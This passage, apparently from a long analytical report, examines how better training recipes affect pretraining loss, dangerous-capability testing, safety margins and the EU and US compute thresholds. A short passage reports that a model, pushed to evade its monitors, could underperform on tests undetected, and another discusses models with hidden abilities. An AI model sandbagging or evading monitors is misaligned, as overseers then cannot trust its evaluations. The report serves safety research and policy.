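The first five rows all concern small-scale pretraining. Ho and colleagues' figure is based on the test scores of much larger models, which also benefit from reinforcement learning and other later training. The gap would make sense if many gains grow with scale or come after pretraining, but the table can't show how much each factor contributes.

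Companies sometimes claim larger savings. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a recipe over ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models. The company also reports matching one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. Part of that gap may arise because developers often train a smaller model for far longer than is compute-efficient, to make it cheaper to run. A rival that aims only for the lowest loss can match such a model with less training compute, even if its optimizer and architecture are no better.

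### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave outsiders their first detailed look at pretraining progress inside a leading company. As part of a proposal for common limits on AI development, it published the loss of 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the best recent models below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76.

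Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Standard scaling laws would instead suggest that, with steady growth in compute and no change of recipe or data, progress in loss should slow down. If $\alpha$ is 0.15, every tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the loss above the minimum. If the loss starts 0.40 above the minimum, the first tenfold increase lowers it by 0.12 and the second by only 0.08.

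The factor of seven is quite uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The slow early trend matters most because it is the denominator of the ratio. If the loss had really fallen by 0.04 a year before 2026 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be just under four.

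There are reasons to suspect the early trend is too flat. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, raises the concern that the record may not correct for this. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's average loss per token is 0.90. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well will have an average loss of about 0.95, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. That increase would hide about two years of progress at the early rate. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

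### What could have caused the acceleration?

Even if the acceleration is real, it may have little to do with a sudden improvement in recipes. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and could then use computing power it already had for a few larger runs in quick succession. The company had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its new base model, known as Spud, arrived in about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

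On this account, the steep part of the curve is mostly delayed progress, and the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has caught up. gw treats this as the default hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It fits the record well, since loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. But gw's timeline relies on guesses about which base model each product uses.

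*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve. METR sees an acceleration there too, but a less clear one. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This somewhat supports gw's explanation, because a company that had not stalled would have less catching up to do. But the two companies measured loss on different text, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

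None of this evidence isolates the optimizer's effect. OpenAI's graph plots loss against time, but Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that plotting it against training compute would be more useful. Without compute figures, readers can't distinguish a larger training run from a more efficient recipe. The training data is another possible explanation. The test text is code, so adding more code to the pretraining mix could lower the loss substantially with no change to the optimizer or architecture. Raschka lists the share of code among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

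Nor can we convert the fall in loss into an amount of compute. Take the drop from 0.91 to 0.76, and assume again that $\alpha$ is 0.15. If the lowest possible loss were zero, the drop would be worth about 3 times as much compute. If the lowest possible loss were 0.5, it would be worth about 21 times as much:

$$\left(\frac{0.91-0.5}{0.76-0.5}\right)^{1/0.15} \approx 21$$

Either figure would also combine the effects of more compute, better data and a better recipe.

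Two broader measures of ability, which combine many tests, also show no matching acceleration in early 2026. One is from METR and the other from the research group Epoch AI. METR researchers have proposed an explanation, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise test scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on better base models and better use of tokens to different degrees over time.

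Measuring a recipe's efficiency gain by pretraining loss leaves out much of what a better recipe can do. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with almost no change in loss, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic raised capability scores considerably but barely affected loss.

OpenAI could separate the possible causes with an experiment like Patel and Han's. It could train four small models with equal compute, one for each combination of the 2024 or 2026 recipe with the 2024 or 2026 data. It could also replace only the optimizer in the older recipe to measure how much of the gain came from that change. The company would have to repeat this at several sizes, since a gain that is negligible in a small model may be large at the frontier, or the reverse.

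## Can dangerous-capability tests find what another recipe would bring out?

Dangerous-capability tests can estimate fairly closely what a finished model could do after a little more training, provided the testers fine-tune it and search for good settings. They reveal very little about the model that the same data and compute would have produced under another recipe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have safety frameworks that tie precautions to test results, but none of these frameworks sets a minimum amount of work for bringing out a model's abilities, or a numerical safety margin.

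### How a test is run

Testing starts with a threat model, a description of how someone might use AI to cause severe harm and which abilities they would need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among leading developers, describes three approaches. In biology, the approach that needs the fewest resources is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment measures the skill that experts think is holding attackers back, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a simulated version of several steps of an attack, and testers compare the success rates of those who have the model's help and those who don't.

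Cyber tests are often "capture the flag" exercises. The model gets access to a computer with a planted weakness and has to retrieve a hidden string of text, so a program can score the result. To test autonomy, developers use long software tasks. In SWE-bench, for example, a model has to resolve problems that users reported in real software projects.

Automated tests are quick, so developers usually run them first and bring in experts if the scores are high. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the automated tests have score thresholds set in advance, and an internal committee can then order "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model.

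A change of recipe can skew the results of each approach in a different way. Comparing benchmark scores relies on general ability being a good guide to dangerous ability. Yano and colleagues' models trained without learning-rate decay scored lower than ordinary models before fine-tuning but higher afterwards, so comparing scores before fine-tuning could clear the model that would become more capable. The Frontier Model Forum also lists perplexity on scientific text as an early indicator, which would have the same problem. It recommends comparing models at similar stages of development and acknowledges that two models with similar general scores can differ in a narrow, risky area.

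With bottlenecks, a small change can matter a great deal. Suppose a task has five steps, and a novice using the model succeeds at four of them 95% of the time and at the fifth 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

$$0.95^4 \times 0.20 \approx 16\%$$

Suppose a task has five steps, and a model succeeds 95% of the time on each of the first four but only 20% of the time on the fifth. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is about 16%. If another training recipe raises the success rate on the fifth step to 80%, the chance of completing the task rises to about 65%. The average success rate per step rises only from 80% to 92%, so a test that averages over the steps would understate the change.

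Threat simulations avoid these assumptions but need many people. If a novice succeeds with probability $p_1$ without the model and $p_2$ with it, detecting the difference 90% of the time takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people in each group. For success rates of 20% and 40%, that is 105 people per group. A developer might do this for one important model, but hardly for every new version.

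### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's framework has the most detailed instructions on elicitation. OpenAI wants its tests to show roughly everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of the AI model. Testers should use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI treats the result of any single round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

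OpenAI repeats that principle in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, and promises "appropriate safety margins". Its example of a margin is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever the company can't rule this out. OpenAI soon had to apply that rule to its coming model Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, the highest in its framework. For cybersecurity, OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. In this case the cautious assumption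 was correct, and it gave OpenAI time to tighten security before release.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that an alert should come before a model reaches a critical level between full assessments. Testers "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", and Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. The framework gives no figure for the distance between an alert threshold and a critical level.

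Google also recognizes that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does, so it can use its own pace of research as evidence. That is reasonable if the results depend on effort, but a rival with a better training recipe might get more from a similar model without trying any harder.

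According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), earlier versions called for using 1% of compute for elicitation and for a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, the company replaced these numerical rules with general requirements to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally what further research would add. It said that specific methods can quickly become outdated and that the science was too immature to support a precise buffer. The current version, 3.4, has no specific rule on elicitation and no numerical margin.

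Anthropic had a point about outdated methods. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, so a tester who stopped at 1% couldn't have reproduced it. But outsiders can check whether testers followed a numerical rule. Without one, they have to judge from each report whether the testers tried hard enough.

| Developer | Elicitation | Margin | Testing again |
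|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significant effort" to investigate risks, no specific rule | None in numbers | New risk analysis for a "significantly more capable" model |
| OpenAI | Highest settings, few refusals, best scaffolds, fine-tuning for open weights | Assumes a threshold is crossed if it can't rule this out | New frontier models, major changes in access, unexpected jumps in ability |
| Google | "Appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute | Alert thresholds of unspecified distance | Later versions with material gains that could undermine the safety case |

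Other companies' policies vary more. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated review by METR, lists seven companies with provisions on elicitation and twelve with provisions on accountability. The count includes Anthropic, so the review may predate Anthropic's current policy.

All three companies decide whether to repeat their tests partly by asking whether a model has become more capable, which works only if they notice the improvement. After a round of post-training, Google looks at a version's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. If the new recipe improved only a narrow skill, the general benchmarks could miss it. When a model is below OpenAI's High threshold, OpenAI presumes that versions it fine-tunes, compresses or distills from that model need no extra safety measures, "barring reason to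 believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". This avoids a lot of unnecessary testing, but a good recipe can produce a large gain with little training.

This question arises even when only a model's settings change. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it didn't repeat most of its safety tests on the version that works on several attempts in parallel. It did test that version's biological abilities separately, because the standard version was already near a threshold. Doing extra tests on models near a threshold makes sense if the standard test is accurate enough to identify them.

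### How much can testers bring out?

Elicitation can produce large gains with little compute. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) set a budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which costs a few tens of dollars to rent for that long. Without help from a stronger model, they improved an AI agent's performance on a set of capture-the-flag exercises by more than 40% relative to the baseline. A gain of that size would take an agent from solving half the exercises to solving more than 70% of them. These exercises are far easier than attacking a well-protected company, so the same effort might add much less there.

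Testers normally don't know everything a model can do, so they can't tell how much they have missed. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) got around this in *The Elicitation Game* by hiding abilities that they knew their models had and then trying to recover them. Prompting recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but for one type of hidden coding ability, only fine-tuning worked. This is a good reason not to rely on prompts alone, although a hidden skill is easier to recover than one a model has only partly learned.

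OpenAI used fine-tuning as a test before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High threshold. It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier.

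This is a much stronger test than prompting the released model, since few attackers could match OpenAI's experience with reinforcement learning. The gap to o3 also provided a rough safety margin. But the study measured what one team could achieve with mid-2025 methods. A later reinforcement-learning recipe might bring out more capability in gpt-oss, as DAPO did with Qwen2.5-32B, and OpenAI can't take the weights back.

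Fine-tuning can also fail because of ordinary settings such as the learning rate. Many people use LoRA, a method that saves compute and memory by training small additional matrices instead of the original weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for training all the weights. A tester who switched to LoRA but kept the old learning rate would probably conclude that the model had little latent capability. The choice of optimizer may matter as well, since a model pretrained with Muon can forget more when fine-tuned with AdamW.

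A proper search therefore has to test combinations of settings. Trying every combination of two fine-tuning methods, five learning rates and three amounts of data takes 30 runs. If each run used 0.1% of the pretraining compute, the search would use 3%, three times the share in Anthropic's old rule. Testers can use less compute by stopping poor runs early, but settings that start slowly sometimes finish best, as Khatri and colleagues found with reinforcement learning.

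A model might also score low on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected.

### A model that passes until someone tunes it

Suppose a developer has an automated biology test with 100 questions and requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A new model scores 35% with default settings. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 44%, so the model seems safely below the limit. The testers then try 12 combinations of prompt, learning rate and amount of fine-tuning, and the model scores 55% with the best one.

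The developer can no longer say that the model is below the limit, but the 55% may be partly luck. Picking the highest of 12 scores favors settings that happened to do well on these questions. If every setting had a true success rate $p$ and the errors were independent, the best of the 12 would on average score

$$p + 1.63\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

If all 12 settings had a true rate of 47% and independent errors, the highest score would average 55%. The bias is smaller in practice because the settings face the same questions, so their errors are partly shared. Evaluators can avoid it by choosing the setting with one set of questions and measuring it with another. If the chosen setting scores 55% on 400 new questions, the 95% confidence interval is 50.1% to 59.9%, barely enough to conclude that the model exceeds the 50% limit. If it scores 53%, the interval includes 50%, but a developer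 following OpenAI's rule would still treat the limit as crossed.

Even if the true rate were 47%, the default test would have been badly wrong, because it would have shown a 15-point gap to the limit when the real gap was three points.

The search can't establish the highest score the model could reach, but its progress can suggest whether trying more settings would help. If the best score had reached 55% after six settings and six more failed to improve it, similar settings probably won't add much. If the best score was still rising at the twelfth, the testers stopped too early. In either case, a method nobody has thought of yet could still raise the score, which is the reason to have a safety margin.

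### Measuring a margin in compute

One way to set a margin is to convert every improvement into an equivalent amount of training compute. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) did this for prompting, tools, fine-tuning and other improvements made after pretraining. The compute-equivalent gain $g$ is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a score as much as the improvement does:

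$$S_{\text{default}}(gC) = S_{\text{improved}}(C)$$

Most of the surveyed improvements raised performance more than a fivefold increase in compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates are old and come from much weaker models, but the estimation method still applies.

To use it, a developer needs to know how scores rise with compute. Suppose that on the biology test above, earlier models with default settings gained $b = 8$ points each time training compute doubled. Raising a score by $\Delta S$ points is then worth

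$$g = 2^{\Delta S/b}$$

so the jump from 35% to 55% is worth a factor of $2^{2.5}$, or 5.7. A developer that couldn't afford the search could instead require a safety factor $m$, meaning that a model passes only if it would stay below the limit with $m$ times as much compute:

$$S_{\text{test}} + b\log_2 m < 50$$

With a factor of 6, a model would have to score below 29% at default settings to pass, so the model in the example would correctly fail.

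The table applies the formula to gains of different sizes. The efficiency gains for optimizers and open recipes come from studies by Wen and colleagues and by Patel and Han, but the effect on the test score depends on the invented slope.

| What the margin covers | Factor | Points | Default score must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better optimizer, at the top of Wen and colleagues' range | 1.4 | 4 | 46% |
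| Six years of better open model recipes | 3.7 | 15 | 35% |
| A sixfold buffer | 6 | 21 | 29% |
| Fourfold growth before the next test and a fivefold gain after pretraining | 20 | 35 | 15% |

A small margin covers a new optimizer that only saves compute, but improvements after pretraining need a much larger one. Because the factors multiply, a developer that tries to cover everything soon sets a limit that almost any useful model would exceed. The developer would then have to add safeguards to harmless models or start ignoring the limit.

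The formula also assumes that scores rise steadily with compute. If a skill appears abruptly, a model can score near zero until shortly before it becomes dangerous, and a margin based on its earlier progress will be far too small. A single compute-equivalent gain also can't describe every skill. A change that improves mathematics as much as five times the compute would may do nothing for laboratory work, so testers would have to estimate the gain separately in each area.

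How long a margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes overall capability as "effective compute", the product of training compute and the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute and efficiency each grow threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts

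$$12 \times \frac{\ln 6}{\ln 9} \approx 9.8 \text{ months}$$

Cotra reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. If the pace in the example doubled, the margin would last only 4.9 months. Anthropic publishes its regular risk reports every three to six months, so such a margin could run out between two reports. However, Anthropic also promises separate analyses for significantly more capable models.

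That calculation applies to the developer's next models. A better pretraining recipe can't improve a model that has already finished pretraining, so the margin for a released model only has to cover better prompts, better tools and further training.

### These weights, or another training run

The question of what another recipe would bring out therefore has two meanings. The first is what the existing weights could do after modest further training. Testers can estimate this by fine-tuning the model, trying many settings and leaving a margin for methods they don't know. More effort improves the estimate, and testers can compare the cost of each capability gain with an attacker's budget.

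The other question is what would have happened if the developer had used the same data and compute but a different optimizer, schedule or weight decay. Work on the existing model can't answer this. Fine-tuning can teach it a missing skill, but that doesn't show whether another pretraining run would have produced the skill without fine-tuning. A skill may also appear with some random seeds and not others, and testers have seen only the result of one seed with one recipe.

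A developer can learn something about what a new recipe will bring out by trying it at small scale first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it carried out smaller runs to check the model's behavior and the safeguards. The same runs could also provide early scores on dangerous-capability tests. Forecasts based on those scores would work best for skills that improve smoothly with scale, and a small run may give no warning of a skill that appears only in larger models.

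Developers can reply that they test the model they ship, and that a model nobody has trained can't hurt anyone. This is a good answer for a closed model whose weights stay fixed. Users can change the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, and can sometimes fine-tune the model through the developer's service, but they can't change its pretraining. If the tests cover everything users can do, the results of another recipe don't matter to the safety of that release.

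Dangerous-capability tests give a weaker answer once other people have the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can apply any later training recipe to it, even one invented years after the release, so attackers may use a model that the developer never tested. Developers of open models therefore need a larger safety margin, because they can't withdraw the model or add safeguards to every copy if a later test goes badly. Theft creates a similar problem for closed models, and Anthropic explicitly considers stolen or modified weights in its recommendations. In both cases, though, the pretraining recipe is fixed, and anyone who wants a different one has to pay for a new pretraining run.

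Later updates are a problem even when the weights remain private. Developers often put the same base model through new rounds of reinforcement learning and release the result as an improved version. OpenAI noted in its *Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm", and that this lets it release models more often. If the recipe changes between January and June, a test of the January version is weak evidence about the June version. Developers can solve this by testing every substantial update. All three frameworks provide for some retesting, but a quick screen of general abilities has to be sensitive enough to trigger the retest.

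The most direct evidence would come from running dangerous-capability tests on models that differ only in their recipe. Han, Wen, Yano and their colleagues compared recipes by loss, general knowledge and reasoning problems. Any claim that the differences they found would carry over to biology or hacking is an inference. Small models are of limited use for checking it because, whatever the recipe, they may score close to chance, as Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models did on MMLU. Pretraining a much larger model several times would be very expensive.

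A developer could run a cheaper experiment with reinforcement learning. It could take one capable base model, train copies with two or more recipes and several seeds each, and give every copy the same automated tests in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy. To keep the comparison fair, the developer would tune the settings for each recipe and use equal compute. Developers already train variants like these when they choose a recipe, so the main extra work would be running the tests on the versions they reject.

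## Do compute thresholds still catch the most capable models?

Compute thresholds do not always catch the most capable models. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, which is the threshold in California and New York. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower and probably still catches most leading models. But if training became six times as efficient every year, a tenfold margin would last only about 15 months.

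### What the laws count

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including testing for serious dangers and reporting serious incidents. A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to meet this test once its training compute passes $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

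The Act's preamble counts compute from pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the Act treat a model as general-purpose only if its compute exceeds $10^{23}$ FLOP and it generates text, images or video.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, that threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP. Reinforcement learning at the 3.75% share that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would take about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a ninth of the threshold. A company could therefore bring out a substantial latent capability in another developer's open model without taking on any of a developer's duties.

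California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the definition, which counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", but doesn't mention synthetic data. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute on the model, so a company that fine-tunes another developer's model doesn't seem to qualify.

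SB 53 adds a revenue test. According to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis, a developer that meets only the compute test has to publish a fairly brief transparency report. One with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and revenue test, according to Rijo. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster says Illinois will also require annual independent audits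 of large frontier developers from 2028.

Four invented developers show how the EU and Californian tests differ. The compute figure is for each developer's largest model.

| Compute and revenue | EU presumption | SB 53 transparency report | SB 53 safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, $10 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, no revenue | Yes | Yes | No |
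| $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, $10 billion | Yes | No | No |
| $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, $10 billion | No | No | No |

The procedures for changing the threshold also differ. The AI Act directs the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the Legislature. An earlier draft of the law, described in a July 2025 California Assembly analysis, would have let the attorney general update the definition directly.

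### Why legislators chose compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Compute is also cheap to measure. A developer can tell before training begins whether a model will cross the threshold by multiplying the planned number of parameters by the planned number of tokens and by six. Tests of dangerous capabilities cost far more and mostly happen after the developer has paid for training and the weights exist.

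Heim and Koessler propose compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer study, so that regulators don't have to examine thousands of small ones. They don't think it should decide which precautions a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, takes a similar view. It rates compute as the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's development cost, but says it would usually work best combined with other measures.

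Sara Hooker made the case against in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of Hooker's examples is that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, outperforms Falcon 180B, which came out seven months earlier. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Llama had 8 billion and trained on 15 trillion:

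$$6 \times (1.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{24}$$

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

The weaker model had used five times as much compute. A threshold of $10^{24}$ would have caught Falcon and missed Llama.

Hooker also objects that training compute leaves out the compute a model uses when people run it. A model's training compute is the same whether it reasons for an hour before answering or answers at once. Distillation causes a similar problem, because a small model can learn skills from a large one without repeating the large one's training.

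Because Kimi K2 is designed to use only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised the same concern about California's SB 53, pointing out that it wouldn't cover DeepSeek's models, even though US government testers had found them much easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

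These examples don't fully answer Heim and Koessler, because a developer with a better recipe can also apply it to a larger run. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while those with the most compute reach new levels first. A threshold can therefore keep catching the best models while it misses more and more models that are as capable as last year's best. That is reasonable if the purpose of the law is to learn about new abilities when they first appear, but not if it is to control everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability.

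In SB 53 (2025), California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's disclosure shows that the state thresholds can also miss frontier models. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used under $10^{26}$ FLOP, and many used considerably less. Kaplan also attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. They are therefore directly comparable with SB 53's definition.

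"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the forum member Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. An estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, goes further and suggests that Mythos is large enough to make good use of about $10^{27}$. It assumes 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

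$$6 \times (1.2 \times 10^{12}) \times (1.44 \times 10^{14}) \approx 10^{27}$$

Neither input is public, and Kaplan says that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Consistent with this, Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models initially took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but now thinks that several of them were below $10^{26}$.

Numerical precision is one source of such errors. Outsiders often estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of a run, but a chip performs more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Nesov puts the ratio at 2 on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 on the new Rubin generation. Someone who guesses the wrong format can therefore misjudge whether a model exceeds a legal threshold.

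This weakens a common argument for thresholds, that outsiders can check them. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favor definitions that people outside the developer can verify. An auditor with access to chip records or cloud bills could probably do much better than a forum member. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on compute providers. Their records could have served as a second source.

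The practical effect on Anthropic is smaller than it first appears. If any of its models passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, and its revenue makes it a large one, so it has to publish a safety framework however little compute its other models used. A training run that has only just started also counts if the developer intends it to pass the threshold. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic could legally release a highly capable model of $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP without one, though it publishes such reports anyway. A company that never passed the threshold wouldn't have to publish either document, even if its models were just as capable.

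The disclosure may also make the smaller models seem less dependent on large training runs than they were. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from Mythos. If so, Opus 4.8's own training compute leaves out most of the computation that produced its abilities. Regulators could count a share of the teacher model's training compute, but they would need a rule for dividing it among all the models distilled from it.

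The consequences could be greater for international agreements. Some proposals would slow AI development by monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a frontier model, and backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough, or may be soon. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If the first Fable model took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, reproducing the model would still take $10^{26}$ FLOP. Both of Nesov's numbers are guesses, so the disclosure is a reason to expect such monitoring to fail sooner, but it isn't enough to predict when.

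### Two examples near the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with $10^{11}$ parameters on $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ tokens:

$$C = 6 \times 10^{11} \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

This is 10% below the EU threshold. If the developer's recipe is 1.4 times as efficient as an older one, the model is as good as an older model that took

$$1.4 \times (9 \times 10^{24}) = 1.26 \times 10^{25}$$

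The Act would presume that the older model has systemic risk, but not the new one.

Wen and colleagues found optimizer gains of up to 1.4, but Muon's gain fell to 1.1 in their largest models. With a gain of 1.1, the equivalent older run is $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, still just under the threshold. A new optimizer alone would therefore rarely change a model's legal status. Improving every part of the recipe could, since the gain of 3.7 that Patel and Han measured over six years would make the run equivalent to $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

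The counting rules can matter as much as the optimizer. Reinforcement learning at DeepSeek's 3.75% would bring the total to $9.3 \times 10^{24}$, which is still below the threshold. But suppose the developer also had a model of the same size write 6 trillion tokens of synthetic training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times (6 \times 10^{12}) = 1.2 \times 10^{24}$$

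Pretraining and synthetic data then total $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which puts the model over the $10^{25}$ threshold. California's definition doesn't list compute used to generate synthetic data, so careful lawyers could disagree about whether SB 53 applies to a model near $10^{26}$ FLOP.

The second example concerns time. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, a level of ability that takes $C_0$ today will take

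$$C(t) = C_0\, g^{-t}$$

after $t$ years. With the gain of about sixfold a year from Ho and colleagues, what took $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ a year later and $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ after two years. A model that was just large enough for SB 53 would have an equally capable successor below even the EU threshold in

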